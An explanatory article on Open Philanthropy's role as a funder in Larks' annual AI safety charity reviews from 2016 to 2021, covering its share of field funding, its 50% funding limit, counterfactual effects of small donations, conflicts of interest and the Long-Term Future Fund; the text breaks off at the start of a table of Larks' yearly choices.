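# Open Philanthropy in Larks' AI charity reviews, 2016–2021

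## What were Larks' reviews, and how much of the field's money came from Open Philanthropy?

Larks' reviews are six long posts comparing charities that work on AI safety, the research field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. A donor writing under the name Larks published one near the end of each year from 2016 to 2021 on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites with many readers in the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to find where a gift does the most good. For those who had already chosen AI as their cause, Larks described what each charity had produced and spent in the past year and how much money it still held.

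Over the same period, the foundation Open Philanthropy became the field's largest funder. A donor using the reviews therefore had to judge both how good a charity's work was and whether a much richer donor would fund it anyway.

### How Larks compared the charities

Larks modelled the reviews on the work of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities to donors based on their cost-effectiveness, and of securities analysts, who study companies for investors. Each review aimed to judge an organisation's output for the year relative to its budget. This gives the average amount of good research per dollar already spent. Donors need to know how much good the next dollar will do, so Larks treated the average as a starting point, to be adjusted for factors such as a charity's room to grow.

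Most of Larks' work was reading a large number of papers each year, counted from December to November so that a December post would not miss a month. In the first review, Larks asked how much each paper added to the understanding of a problem and how replaceable it was, meaning whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. Larks gave little weight to conferences and public outreach, because an outsider can hardly tell who deserves the credit for them and because Larks thought progress would come from persuading AI researchers through good technical work. Larks judged organisations rather than individual researchers, on the ground that this keeps organisations accountable to their funders.

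This method favours old charities over new ones. Larks acknowledged this and defended it, arguing that a new group, like a startup, should first get money from people who know it well, and turn to less expert donors once it has a record they can check.

From 2018, Larks also estimated how many years of spending each charity's reserves would cover. In the later reviews, Larks divided cash plus promised grants by the next year's budget. AI Impacts, a small group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, had about $190,000 at the end of 2020 and planned to spend $200,000 in 2021, which comes to 0.95 years. Larks read a low figure as a sign of urgency, but warned that the data had many problems and were only suggestive.

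Larks' reviews had no common unit for comparing the charities' outputs. GiveWell can estimate the years of life that a health programme adds, and an analyst can look at profits, but nobody can observe how much a theorem or a policy paper has lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe. Larks therefore made the final choice subjectively, and admitted in the 2017 review to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

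This is also why Larks printed that choice in rot13, a code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along the alphabet. Anyone can decode it in seconds with a free tool, but it keeps readers from seeing the answer by accident. Larks wanted them to reach their own conclusion first.

The verdicts rest on one person's reading, done around a day job. Larks admitted to not having checked all the proofs and, in places, to not following the mathematics. Larks had also been a summer fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley charity known for mathematical work on AI alignment and one of the main subjects of the reviews. However, Larks disclosed this connection and showed most of the charities a draft of the sections about them. The budgets and grant sizes, which are what we need for estimating Open Philanthropy's share of the funding, are more reliable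 than the judgements of quality.

### Open Philanthropy and its share of the money

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and separated from it in 2017. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gives to many causes, and in 2016 it decided to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *Longtermist Funders*, an undated wiki page on large donors, lists it under that name with more than $4 billion in grants since 2014.

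A funder this large can affect how much difference other donors' gifts make. The counterfactual effect of a gift is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Fungibility is the ease with which money given for one purpose frees other money for a different purpose. Crowding out occurs when one funder's gift causes another to give less. If Open Philanthropy supplies most of a charity's income and takes account of what others give, a small donor's gift may change Open Philanthropy's spending more than the charity's.

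The table below shows Open Philanthropy's AI grants from 2016 to 2020 by award year. The amounts come from Larks' reviews, except for the OpenAI grant, which uses Open Philanthropy's own figure. The totals for 2016 to 2019 are minimums because they include only the largest grants for which the reviews gave amounts. For example, they don't include all eleven AI grants that Larks counted in 2018. The 2020 figure is Larks' estimate for the whole year.

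| Year | Grants | Total | Total without OpenAI and CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI, $0.5m; part of CHAI's starting funds of over $5m | at least $0.5m | at least $0.5m |
| 2017 | OpenAI, $30m; MIRI, $3.75m; PULSE at UCLA, $1.5m | at least $35.25m | at least $5.25m |
| 2018 | FHI, $13.4m; Carl Shulman, to pass on to others, $5m; PhD fellowships, $1.1m | at least $19.5m | at least $19.5m |
| 2019 | CSET, $55m; European Summer Program on Rationality, $0.5m | at least $55.5m | at least $0.5m |
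| 2020 | 21 AI grants and several related ones | about $19m | about $19m |

CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at UC Berkeley in 2016. FHI is the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford. PULSE is a law school programme with a group working on AI policy. Some of the money in the table did not go to AI safety. FHI could spend some of its grant on other risks, and Larks expected only some of Shulman's $5 million to fund AI work.

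Grants to OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) account for $85 million of the roughly $130 million in the table, or about two-thirds. Both are hard to classify. OpenAI had a safety team but was also trying to build advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy got a seat on its board with the grant. CSET is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the US government on the security implications of new technologies, and Larks described its work in 2019 as mainly about near-term AI issues. Small gifts were unlikely to go to either organization. In 2016 Larks doubted that more donations would do much for OpenAI, which had $1 billion in pledges, and in 2019 Larks assumed that CSET needed no more money. The table's last column is more useful for a donor choosing among the research charities.

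Open Philanthropy's share of the field's money depends heavily on which other funders one counts. The 2020 review has the best data, because in it Larks estimated the AI spending of three grant-makers. Open Philanthropy gave about $19 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, gave about $1.2 million to AI work in the one round whose results were public. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and makes grants to reduce existential risk, gave about $1.5 million, about two-thirds of it to AI. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied about 90% of what the three gave for AI. Larks expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second round to be at least as large as its first, and an equal second round would lower that share to about 85%.

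That calculation leaves out everyone who gave directly to a charity. According to the 2019 review, MIRI, CHAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI, a small research group run by Seth Baum), the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Median Group planned to spend about $10.4 million between them in 2020. If none of this came from the three grant-makers, Open Philanthropy's share would be just under 60%. Open Philanthropy was in fact funding several of these groups, which would raise its share, but the estimate also leaves out other institutes and everything that companies such as DeepMind spent on their own safety teams, which would lower it. Larks made neither calculation, and neither gives a true total for the field. They suggest that in an ordinary year, without a grant as large as CSET's, Open Philanthropy provided well over half of the charitable money visible in the reviews.

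The two unusual years, 2017 and 2019, look very different. If all other giving in a year is assumed to be $10 million, about the combined budget of those five groups, Open Philanthropy's known 2017 grants make up 78% of the total with OpenAI included and 34% without it. For 2019 the share is 85% with CSET, which received nearly all of the grant money listed in the table for that year. Part of the swing comes from counting each grant in full in the year it was made, although Open Philanthropy promised the OpenAI money over three years and the CSET money over five. If the two grants are spread evenly over their terms, the shares become 60% for 2017 and 68% for 2019, which then includes $10 million for OpenAI and $11 million for CSET. These percentages only illustrate how much the two grants matter, because other funders probably gave less than $10 million in 2017, when MIRI spent only $1.9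 million.

The latest available estimate of the current share is in *Longtermist Funders*, and it is weak. A table there lists Coefficient Giving as providing $65 million a year, about 55% of all AI safety funding, which implies a total near $118 million. Elsewhere on the page, the share is about 60% of "external" funding, which presumably excludes AI companies' spending on themselves. The page also lists the foundation's AI safety spending in 2024 as around $50 million. If that figure replaces the $65 million and other funders' giving stays the same, the share drops to a little under half. A fair reading is between 50% and 60%, but the page does not show which year the main figure describes or which grants it includes.

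### How the foundation got an entry of its own

In the 2016 review, Larks treated Open Philanthropy more as a fellow evaluator than as a funder. Open Philanthropy had published an assessment of MIRI that year, which Larks discussed under prior literature. The assessment was equivocal, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, less than it could have given. Larks' main complaint was that the assessment did not compare MIRI with any other charity, so it could not help someone choose between them.

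Larks also disputed part of Open Philanthropy's method. The foundation had asked to concentrate on papers by MIRI's recent hires, reasoning that new donations would pay for more people like them. Larks worried that a charity's productive new staff might hide a fall in its founders' output, just as a company can buy growth in a small new division to hide the decline of its main business.

Open Philanthropy's funding was more prominent in Larks' 2017 review. Larks described Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy and also ran the LTFF, as probably the most important financier of AI safety work, and listed the foundation's grants to MIRI and OpenAI among the year's major developments. Neither the 2017 review nor the 2018 one gave the foundation its own section. The 2018 review mentioned it in the finances of individual charities, in a list of news items, and in a criticism of its practice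 of sometimes covering only about half of a charity's budget.

In 2019, Larks added a part on "capital allocators" for donors who would rather give their money to a specialist than choose a charity themselves, with entries for Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The entry described Open Philanthropy as advising Moskovitz and Tuna on how to give away more than $15 billion. Larks judged that it probably had both the largest pool of capital and the largest team of grant-makers in effective altruism. The $15 billion was for every cause the foundation supported, and AI received a small part of it. Larks added that, as far as Larks knew, Open Philanthropy was not asking the public for donations. Small donors therefore couldn't use the entry as a recommendation, but they could learn from it whose money they were giving alongside.

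Larks declined to assess the foundation's grants that year because of a conflict of interest. The fuller 2020 entry repeated the description of the foundation's size, added the $19 million estimate and reviewed two long research reports by its staff, one on when transformative AI might arrive and one on the computing power of the human brain. Larks also evaluated a grant programme through which Open Philanthropy had been paying for the doctorates of machine learning students since 2018, by scanning the publications of the first group. Over half of these students had produced nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020, and only one had co-written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. The foundation told Larks that part of the programme's purpose was to build a community. Larks disclosed in the same review that their spouse had done some contract work for Open Philanthropy.

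In 2021 the disclosure became much broader. Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest, could not name some of them because of another ethical duty, and advised readers to assume a possible conflict with every organisation under review.

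## Did a small donation still add money where Open Philanthropy was giving?

### The 2017 grant to MIRI

Larks considered this question in the 2017 review. Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years and said it planned to fund roughly half of MIRI's budget. According to Larks, Open Philanthropy made the grant largely because MIRI had impressed one reviewer with its work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

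Spread evenly, the grant comes to $1.25 million a year. That is about 66% of the $1.9 million MIRI spent in 2017, but 36% of the $3.5 million it aimed to spend in 2019, after hiring more researchers and an engineering team. Both percentages are compatible with a plan to pay for half of MIRI's spending. If the grant covered 2017 to 2019 and MIRI's 2018 spending fell midway between the two amounts, total spending over the three years would be $8.1 million, and the grant would cover 46% of that.

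Larks offered three interpretations of the grant and did not choose between them. The most encouraging for donors was that it worked like a 1:1 match. If Open Philanthropy always pays half, every dollar someone else gives MIRI brings another from Open Philanthropy. Larks said one might argue this, but added that "there are clearly game-theoretic problems here", without saying what they were.

A donor and a foundation who both want MIRI to have the money would each prefer the other to pay, because that leaves more of their own money for other causes. Each therefore has a reason to hold back if it expects the other to cover any shortfall. They can also both claim credit for the same money. If each gives a dollar, the donor can claim to have brought in the foundation's dollar, and the foundation can claim that its offer brought in the donor's, so each takes credit for two dollars when they gave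 two in total.

Small donors can also try to be the last to give. In the 2018 review, Larks gave little weight to charities' requests for more than a year of reserves. A reader objected that a charity that raises money once a year would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks agreed that the rule was rather unfair, since it meant "playing donor-of-last-resort with other December donors", and accepted that 18 months might be more reasonable.

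Larks also suggested that the grant could be a signal of MIRI's quality for anyone with faith in Open Philanthropy's process. This is reasonable, but part of that signal wasn't new. The same work on logical induction had been a significant part of why Larks endorsed MIRI in 2016, and Larks refused to give MIRI credit for it a second year in a row. A reader who had accepted the 2016 endorsement therefore learned mainly that another informed person agreed with it.

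The remaining interpretation was that a large grant may make the next donation less valuable, because a charity usually pays for its best projects first. Larks wrote that the grant should lower a donor's estimate of the next dollar's value if MIRI's cost-effectiveness declines over a range of several million dollars. MIRI planned to almost double its spending in two years, so an extra dollar would help pay for new staff. The papers Larks had reviewed were weak evidence of how good those people would be.

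### The 50% limit and its defence

In the 2018 review, Larks took a firmer view and criticised Open Philanthropy for sometimes "artificially limiting their funding to 50% of a charity's need". Some charities told donors that this limit was effectively a 1:1 match. Larks could not recall Open Philanthropy making that argument itself.

Larks considered matching schemes tied to a single charity "somewhat dishonest", but admitted having funded at least one. The usual complaint is that the matching donor would have given the same money without the small donor's gift. GiveWell, which Open Philanthropy grew out of, had criticised donation matching in 2011, so Larks found it ironic that Open Philanthropy had a policy with a similar effect. Larks did not object to schemes that match gifts to any charity the donor chooses, such as those run by employers, and told readers to use them fully.

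Larks also judged individual matching schemes by whether the matching money was likely to be additional. Larks thought the $1 million available to match gifts to MIRI in 2017 was "somewhat plausibly" additional. If that scheme and Open Philanthropy's half share had both worked as full matches, one dollar from a small donor would have brought MIRI four. Donors had reason to doubt this result, especially as Open Philanthropy had not promised to match their gifts.

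Larks objected to the limit mainly because, even in the best case, where other donors pay the second half, the charity has to spend money on marketing and the donors have to spend time on research. In the worst case, nobody else contributes and good projects go unfunded. For example, suppose a charity needs $500,000 from 500 people who give $1,000 each. If each of them spends two hours reading about the charity, they spend 1,000 hours in total to reach a decision that the foundation's staff may already have made.

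The criticism lasted, with small changes. Larks (2019), in *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, described parts of that review, particularly the methodology section, as unchanged from the year before, so the objection probably stood. The 2020 review repeated it but gave the limit as "50% or 60%". The higher figure would make the supposed match more generous, because a foundation that always pays 60% adds $1.50 to every dollar from others. The 2021 review again described its methodology section as largely unchanged.

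The strength of the objection depends on why the foundation stopped at half the budget. If its staff thought the rest was as valuable as anything else they could fund, stopping there wasted other people's time and put good work at risk. If they thought the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, the limit was an ordinary judgement about priorities rather than an artificial one.

Larks' own views also give a reason for some kind of limit. In 2018, Larks warned that a charity with large reserves might "go rogue" because it no longer has to convince donors of its value. A charity that gets its whole budget from one foundation has to convince only that foundation. If it must raise half elsewhere, more people have a reason to check its work, and it loses less of its budget if the foundation withdraws. Some of the research effort Larks complained about goes into that checking.

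GiveWell had faced the same problem earlier with global health charities. It advised Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which could have filled the funding gaps of GiveWell's recommended charities by itself. In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led the work that became Open Philanthropy, described a "giver's dilemma" in which two donors are each willing to fill a charity's whole gap, so each does best by waiting for the other. If Good Ventures had promised to cover whatever was missing, other donors would have had little reason to give. GiveWell therefore recommended that Good Ventures leave part of the gap to them. The dilemma is a good reason for a large funder to commit to a definite contribution, but it does not show that half is the right amount or that AI safety charities could find enough other donors.

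When Open Philanthropy later became Coefficient Giving, it said it wanted to work with many more donors, and it organised its grant-making into funds they could join. Donors who give through a fund don't need to guess how the foundation will respond to their gift, but they leave the choice of charity to its staff.

### Three ways the foundation could respond to a gift

An invented example shows how much the response matters. Suppose a charity has a budget of $1 million, half from a large foundation and half from everyone else. One or more small donors then give an extra $100,000.

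| What the foundation does | Its grant afterwards | Change in the charity's income | Change in money for the foundation's other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its grant fixed | $500,000 | +$100,000 | none |
| Keeps its share at half | $600,000 | +$200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Fills whatever gap remains | $400,000 | none | +$100,000 |

The foundation's response to the gift changes where the money goes but not how much there is, so the last two columns add up to $100,000 in every row. If the foundation keeps its share at half, it adds a second $100,000, which makes the gift seem to do twice as much good as it would beside a fixed grant but leaves the foundation with that much less for other purposes. If it fills the remaining gap, the gift crowds out an equal amount of the foundation's money, which it can spend on something else.

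The gift's effect therefore depends on how good the charity is compared with the foundation's other options. Let *c* be the good done by an extra $100,000 at the charity, and *f* the good done by $100,000 in the foundation's other grants. The gift achieves *c* if the grant is fixed, 2*c* − *f* if the foundation keeps its share at half, and *f* if the foundation fills the gap.

If the charity and the foundation's other grants are equally good at the margin, all three results are the same, and the donor can ignore the foundation's response. If the charity is twice as good, with *f* equal to 1, the results are 2, 3 and 1. If it is only half as good, they are 0.5, 0 and 1, and the apparent match cancels the benefit of the gift. So the foundation's response matters most to donors who disagree with it about where the next dollar should go. It also matters to anyone who cares only about AI, because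 Open Philanthropy could spend the freed money on any of its other causes or save it for later.

Real funders may combine these responses. For example, the foundation might fill any gap in the $1 million budget, up to $500,000. If other donors have given only $400,000, the foundation gives its maximum and the charity is still $100,000 short, so an extra $100,000 donation raises the charity's total by the full amount. If other donors have already given $500,000, the same donation lets the foundation cut its grant from $500,000 to $400,000, and the charity gains nothing.

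A limit on the foundation's share can leave good projects without money, as Larks feared, but a small gift is most useful in those cases, which complicates Larks' objection. If the foundation had no limit and filled every gap, small donors would have almost no influence over how much a charity could spend.

"Half of the budget" is also ambiguous. A foundation might calculate its half from the charity's plans at the start of the year and pay that sum whatever happens. An unexpected gift would then add only its face value. A gift is matched 1:1 only if the foundation pays more when others give more, either straight away or because the charity plans a larger budget for the following year.

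### How Larks used the word "fungibility"

In the 2016 and 2018 reviews, Larks used the word "fungibility" for organisations that do several things with their money, but did not apply it to any of this when discussing the MIRI grant.

The clearest case was the Global Priorities Project, a small policy research group at Oxford that had become part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). In 2016 Larks wrote that joining CEA raised "donor fungibility concerns". CEA used to divide its unrestricted donations among its projects in proportion to the restricted donations each received, so a gift to one project also brought it more unrestricted money. After dropping this rule, CEA could respond to a gift for the Global Priorities Project by moving unrestricted money elsewhere, and Larks was not sure how a donor could ensure that the project benefited. The same review said that belonging to a university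 can also raise fungibility issues, though it may protect a research group against financial mismanagement.

In 2018 Larks applied the word to the Effective Altruism Foundation, a German and Swiss group that had worked on several causes, including the suffering of wild animals. The group replied that it now worked almost entirely on AI and paid for its wild animal research with donations given for that purpose. Larks thought this would remove the concern if true, but noticed that several of the wild animal researchers were still on the team page. Larks did not raise the issue again in the 2020 entry for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which had taken over the group's AI research.

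These cases resemble the gap-filling response in the example, but the remedy is different. A donor can ask a charity to restrict a gift to one project and to show that the project's budget has grown. In 2020, for instance, Larks told readers that if they gave to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, they could restrict their gifts to its work with three named institutes. Such a restriction binds the charity but doesn't prevent Open Philanthropy from giving less.

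### Evidence on how Open Philanthropy responded

The best evidence would be a statement from the foundation of whether it set each grant as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the charity raised, or the amount still missing after other gifts. The date of each decision would also help, because a foundation that decides before a charity's annual fundraiser can't adjust that year's grant to the result. One could also look for years in which a charity's plans stayed the same but it raised much more or less than it expected from other donors. If the foundation's next grant moved in the same direction as those donations, it was probably giving a percentage, and if it moved in the opposite direction, it was probably filling a gap.

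Open Philanthropy had already awarded MIRI a three-year grant when Larks published the 2017 review, so a gift to MIRI that December was unlikely to reduce the grant. In the short run, a donor could expect giving $100,000 to add about $100,000 to MIRI's funding.

The longer run is harder to judge. By the end of 2018, MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, much more than its earlier target. A $1.25 million grant would cover only 26% of that, and covering half would take $2.4 million. Open Philanthropy made further grants to MIRI in 2019 and 2020, so its support was not permanently fixed. But we can't tell from those grants whether it was funding a share of MIRI's budget or filling a gap in it, because MIRI's growing costs would have justified more money either way.

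The 2018 review also includes evidence from Ought, a San Francisco group testing ways to break hard questions into simpler ones. Ought had about half a year of reserves and a projected 2019 budget of around $1 million. It had applied to Open Philanthropy for a renewed grant, and asked Larks to point out that it expected to have room for more funding afterwards. If Ought was right, Open Philanthropy would not fill its whole funding gap, and small donations would have added money. However, Open Philanthropy had not yet made its decision, and Ought had an interest in telling donors that they were still needed.

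Even when a gift raises a charity's income, it may not produce much more research. In 2018, after Open Philanthropy's large grant to FHI, Larks thought a shortage of talented people was holding the institute back more than a shortage of money.

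## Could small donors get advice independent of Open Philanthropy?

Small donors could get advice from outside Open Philanthropy, but the people best placed to give it often had ties to the foundation or to the charities it funded. In 2021 Larks wrote that the foundation's dominance in effective altruism could make independent evaluation difficult, because almost everyone capable of it had received the foundation's money or might want some later.

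Even in 2016, Larks found only two earlier pieces of writing that might help someone judge MIRI. One was Open Philanthropy's assessment. In the other, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at FHI, explained why he was giving to MIRI. Larks thought this was little evidence about whether MIRI was a better choice than FHI, since it would have been inappropriate for Cotton-Barratt to donate to his own employer.

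### The 2016 assessment of MIRI

Open Philanthropy wrote about the MIRI grant at length because it expected other donors to want a frank view of a charity that was hard to judge. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the written papers. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

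Reviewers found most of MIRI's research technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers thought an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce as much in one to three years. The foundation also believed, more tentatively, that MIRI's main agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the foundation might support. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the reviews were weak evidence about its progress.

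The foundation considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but, mainly because of these doubts, gave $500,000 for one year instead. Its reasons included uncertainty about its own verdict, MIRI's early work on the problem of giving an AI the right values, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would signal its attitude. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date and said its plans for growth still relied on continued support from other donors.

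The published explanation was useful because a donor who knew only the size of the grant could easily have mistaken it for praise of the research. Larks' complaint that the explanation didn't compare MIRI with any other charity was largely fair. The foundation compared MIRI's agenda with other lines of research, and the grant with what it expected to give strong academics, but didn't name another charity where a donor's money might do more good.

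### Why the foundation accepted conflicts of interest

Larks also found the assessment's disclosures "painful to read" and wrote that one would normally hope analysts and the people they assess would not live in the same house or be dating coworkers. Larks connected these ties to the foundation's "anti-principles", a list of common rules it had chosen not to follow strictly.

Open Philanthropy had published the list in April 2016 in a post on "hits-based giving". It argued that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good a philanthropist does, much as a few companies produce most of a venture capital fund's profits. It was therefore willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. The rules on the list included justifying every decision fully in writing and putting extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest.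 Open Philanthropy considered the rules sound for many decisions but unsuitable for hits-based giving.

The foundation worried that staff who had to justify each grant to outsiders would avoid good ideas that were hard to explain. It also expected the best opportunities to include ideas that most people overlooked or dismissed. Such an idea may have few supporters, in which case the people who understand it best are likely to know one another.

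This argument fits MIRI well, because few people outside its circle had the background to judge its work. But it is stronger for the foundation than for a small donor. The foundation's leaders can question their staff about a friendship and decide how much to discount their advice, while a small donor can only read the published explanation.

The foundation did take some precautions. It focused on papers by MIRI's newer staff, a choice Larks had objected to, partly to avoid work that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, might have helped to produce. The harsh verdict also suggests that personal ties did not stop the reviewers from criticising MIRI, though the ties could still have affected the decision to give it $500,000 anyway.

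Larks also had conflicts of interest, as a former MIRI intern with friends at many of the charities. In 2017 Larks told readers worried about bias to give extra weight to GCRI, where Larks had no friends. Larks disclosed no tie to Open Philanthropy in the first three reviews, so for those years Larks's advice was fairly independent of the foundation, though not of MIRI.

In December 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff published their own suggestions for individual donors, including recommendations from Dewey and Nick Beckstead. A reader linked to them under Larks' review the same day. The suggestions were closer to what a small donor needed than an assessment of one charity, but they were hardly a second opinion, since Beckstead had led the MIRI investigation and Dewey had done much of the work. But in 2020 Larks noted that the foundation's latest list of suggestions for small donors contained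 nothing on AI or other existential risks.

### Nick Beckstead's two roles

In 2017 Beckstead was choosing grants for both Open Philanthropy and the LTFF. Larks called him "awesome" and thought he was probably much better informed about AI safety than Larks was, but wanted to be sure that "the vitality of the field doesn't depend on a single person".

The worry applies even if the person in charge has excellent judgement. Suppose Beckstead underrated a good project and turned it down at Open Philanthropy. He would probably turn it down at the LTFF for the same reason, whereas an independent LTFF manager might have funded it.

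In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that philanthropy depends on many judgement calls and that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give great weight to the views of key individuals. The foundation later involved more people in some decisions. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), a committee rather than a single officer investigated its February 2019 grant of $2.65 million to MIRI. Larks mentioned the new committee in that year's review.

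More funders don't always bring more independent judgement. In 2021 the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX hired Beckstead to run a foundation they were setting up, which looked likely to become another major funder of the field. Larks expected it to make large and thoughtful grants. The foundation stopped making grants when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

### The Long-Term Future Fund as an alternative

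The LTFF is the best test of whether small donors could delegate their giving to someone independent of Open Philanthropy. It began badly. In 2017 Larks reported that the fund had made one fairly small grant related to AI safety and kept the other 96% of its money.

CEA ran the fund, and in 2018, after other writers criticised it on the EA Forum, CEA replaced the fund's management and promised regular grants. Larks doubted that this would solve the problem. Larks reasoned that Beckstead must have come across many possible grants in his work, and would already have made them if the fund really had a lower bar than Open Philanthropy. Larks accepted, though, that a larger team might find more uncontroversial projects.

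A commenter replied that this was one of the main reasons for the change, and believed that the new managers, unlike Beckstead, had no large pot of other money that was easier to use. Larks called this a good point. It offers a simple explanation for the 96%, because a manager who can pay for a good project from either of two sources will use the more convenient one and leave the LTFF's money unspent.

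The results were better than Larks had expected. By 2019 four people ran the fund, and Larks wrote that many of its grants went to projects that individual donors could not have reached alone. Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) describes a round in which the managers took open applications for about a month and gave $415,697 to 13 recipients, an average of about $32,000. The manager keenest on each grant usually wrote the published explanation for it. Larks admired the long and open write-ups by one manager, Oliver Habryka.

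Larks' remaining complaint was that the fund gave too much to large organisations. They received over a quarter of the money in 2019 and over a third in 2020, including $100,000 for MIRI, which Open Philanthropy already supported. Larks argued in both years that donors use the fund to reach small projects and can assess well-known charities themselves. If the managers choose large charities that a donor would not have picked, that part of the gift is like a mild "tax". One reader of the 2020 review disagreed and was happy for the managers to choose an established group as long as a meaningful share went to projects the reader would never have heard of.

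The fund grew quickly. Larks estimated that it gave $4.96 million in 2021, about two-thirds of it for AI, and that 85% of the money went to grants Larks would also have made. By Larks' estimates, Open Philanthropy spent about $68.5 million on AI over roughly the same period, about 20 times as much as the fund spent on AI.

As the LTFF grew, it became harder for donors to check. It had started to allow anonymous grants, and in December 2021 the total on its website was about eight months out of date, missing 55 grants worth around $3.5 million. CEA's power to veto grants had also become a formality. Larks thought this was a shame, because the one veto Larks knew of had stopped a grant widely considered bad. The fund also had a new link to Open Philanthropy, since money from one of the foundation's grants could now be used to pay the fund's managers.

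In August 2023 EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, announced steps to separate the fund from Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy, would step down as the fund's chair. For a limited period, Open Philanthropy would also give two dollars for every dollar the fund raised from others, up to $3.5 million. These steps made the fund's decisions more independent than its finances, because Open Philanthropy would still provide two-thirds of any matched money.

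In 2025 EA Funds announced that it was merging with CEA, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy's grants. Donors to the LTFF can still expect its managers to make their own choices, but the fund is not financially separate from Open Philanthropy.

### Larks' praise and doubts

In the 2021 review, Larks described Open Philanthropy's grant-makers as extremely capable and praised their strategic thinking, their analysis of individual grants and their feedback to charities. Larks added that the team was arguably small for the amount of money it handled.

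Larks also approved of some grants that let other people decide how to spend the money. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the researcher Carl Shulman $5 million to distribute, which Larks called a good use of money given Shulman's "intellect and expertise". This is slightly at odds with Larks' later criticism of San Francisco Bay Area funders for relying too much on finding one very clever person who "gets it". Larks saw merit in that approach but preferred to put more weight on past results. Although Open Philanthropy chose Shulman, the grant did give one more person the power to choose projects.

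Larks was more cautious about the AI Fellows programme, which began in 2018 with $1.1 million over five years for seven PhD students, or about $31,000 per student per year. Larks read the students' published papers, found some interesting but few relevant to AI safety, and decided it was too early to judge. In 2019 Larks admitted misunderstanding the programme, which was for students interested in the long-term effects of AI and not specifically for safety research.

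In 2021 Larks looked at the first two groups of students and found results not much better than the disappointing ones from 2020. Over half had still published nothing relevant to safety since the start of 2019, and only two had written or co-written a highly relevant paper. Larks also doubted that the programme was building a community, since there was little sign that the students worked together. However, Larks had only scanned the abstracts on the students' websites, and many of the students had not had time to finish a doctorate, so a programme meant to influence whole careers could still succeed.

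Larks wrote more favourably about the foundation's research, calling its 2020 report on AI timelines "supremely detailed" and a 2021 piece on aligning existing models excellent. But in each review from 2019 to 2021, Larks noted that most of the foundation's research was about its own grants and that much of this was not public. In 2019 Larks joked that this was an odd habit for an organisation with "Open" in its name. The public reports could help small donors decide how urgent AI safety was, but were much less help in choosing a charity.

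### Could large donors vouch for secret research?

Small donors would most need a large funder's advice if they could not see a charity's work at all. Larks considered this problem in 2018, after MIRI decided to keep most of its new results private. Some safety research might be dangerous to publish, so donors who insist on seeing everything could push researchers into revealing too much. But a charity that asks for money without showing its work might be wasting that money, or have found nothing worth publishing.

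One of Larks' suggestions was that major donors could act as insiders, who would read the secret work, check that it deserved support and vouch for it to small donors. Alternatively, the charity could decide that it no longer needed small donors. Larks did not know of any such arrangement at MIRI.

Open Philanthropy had already done something similar on a small scale in its 2016 assessment of MIRI. One of the five results it assessed was unpublished work on logical induction, which MIRI asked it to keep confidential. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI presented the result to Dewey and Christiano, who reviewed it for the foundation, but no outside academic examined it. The foundation said it would remain substantially uncertain about the result's importance until MIRI had written it up. The work was public by the time it helped MIRI win a much larger grant in 2017.

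The case suggests that a large donor can inspect private research, but that even expert insiders may struggle to judge it before others have examined it. A grant by itself is also poor evidence that the donor thinks highly of the research, since Open Philanthropy funded MIRI despite its doubts about the research. To be useful, an insider would have to state its opinion of the secret work separately from its other reasons for giving.

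Small donors would also have to consider the insider's interests. A foundation that fills funding gaps has a reason to recommend a charity to other donors, since their gifts save the foundation money. Donors could trust the recommendation more if several funders had read the work and at least one had no plans to fund it.

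## How did Open Philanthropy's grants affect the choice among MIRI, CHAI, FHI and smaller groups?

Open Philanthropy's grants most clearly affected Larks' decisions about CHAI and FHI, which at times seemed to have little use for more money. They mattered less for MIRI. Larks gave to MIRI while Open Philanthropy's support for it was growing, and stopped mainly because MIRI had started keeping its research secret. GCRI appealed to Larks because it produced a lot of work with very little money.

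The table shows Larks' decisions in four of the six years, decoded from rot13.

| Year | Where Larks chose to give | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI; a smaller gift to GCRI | MIRI's work was harder to replace, and FHI's was more likely to prove useful |
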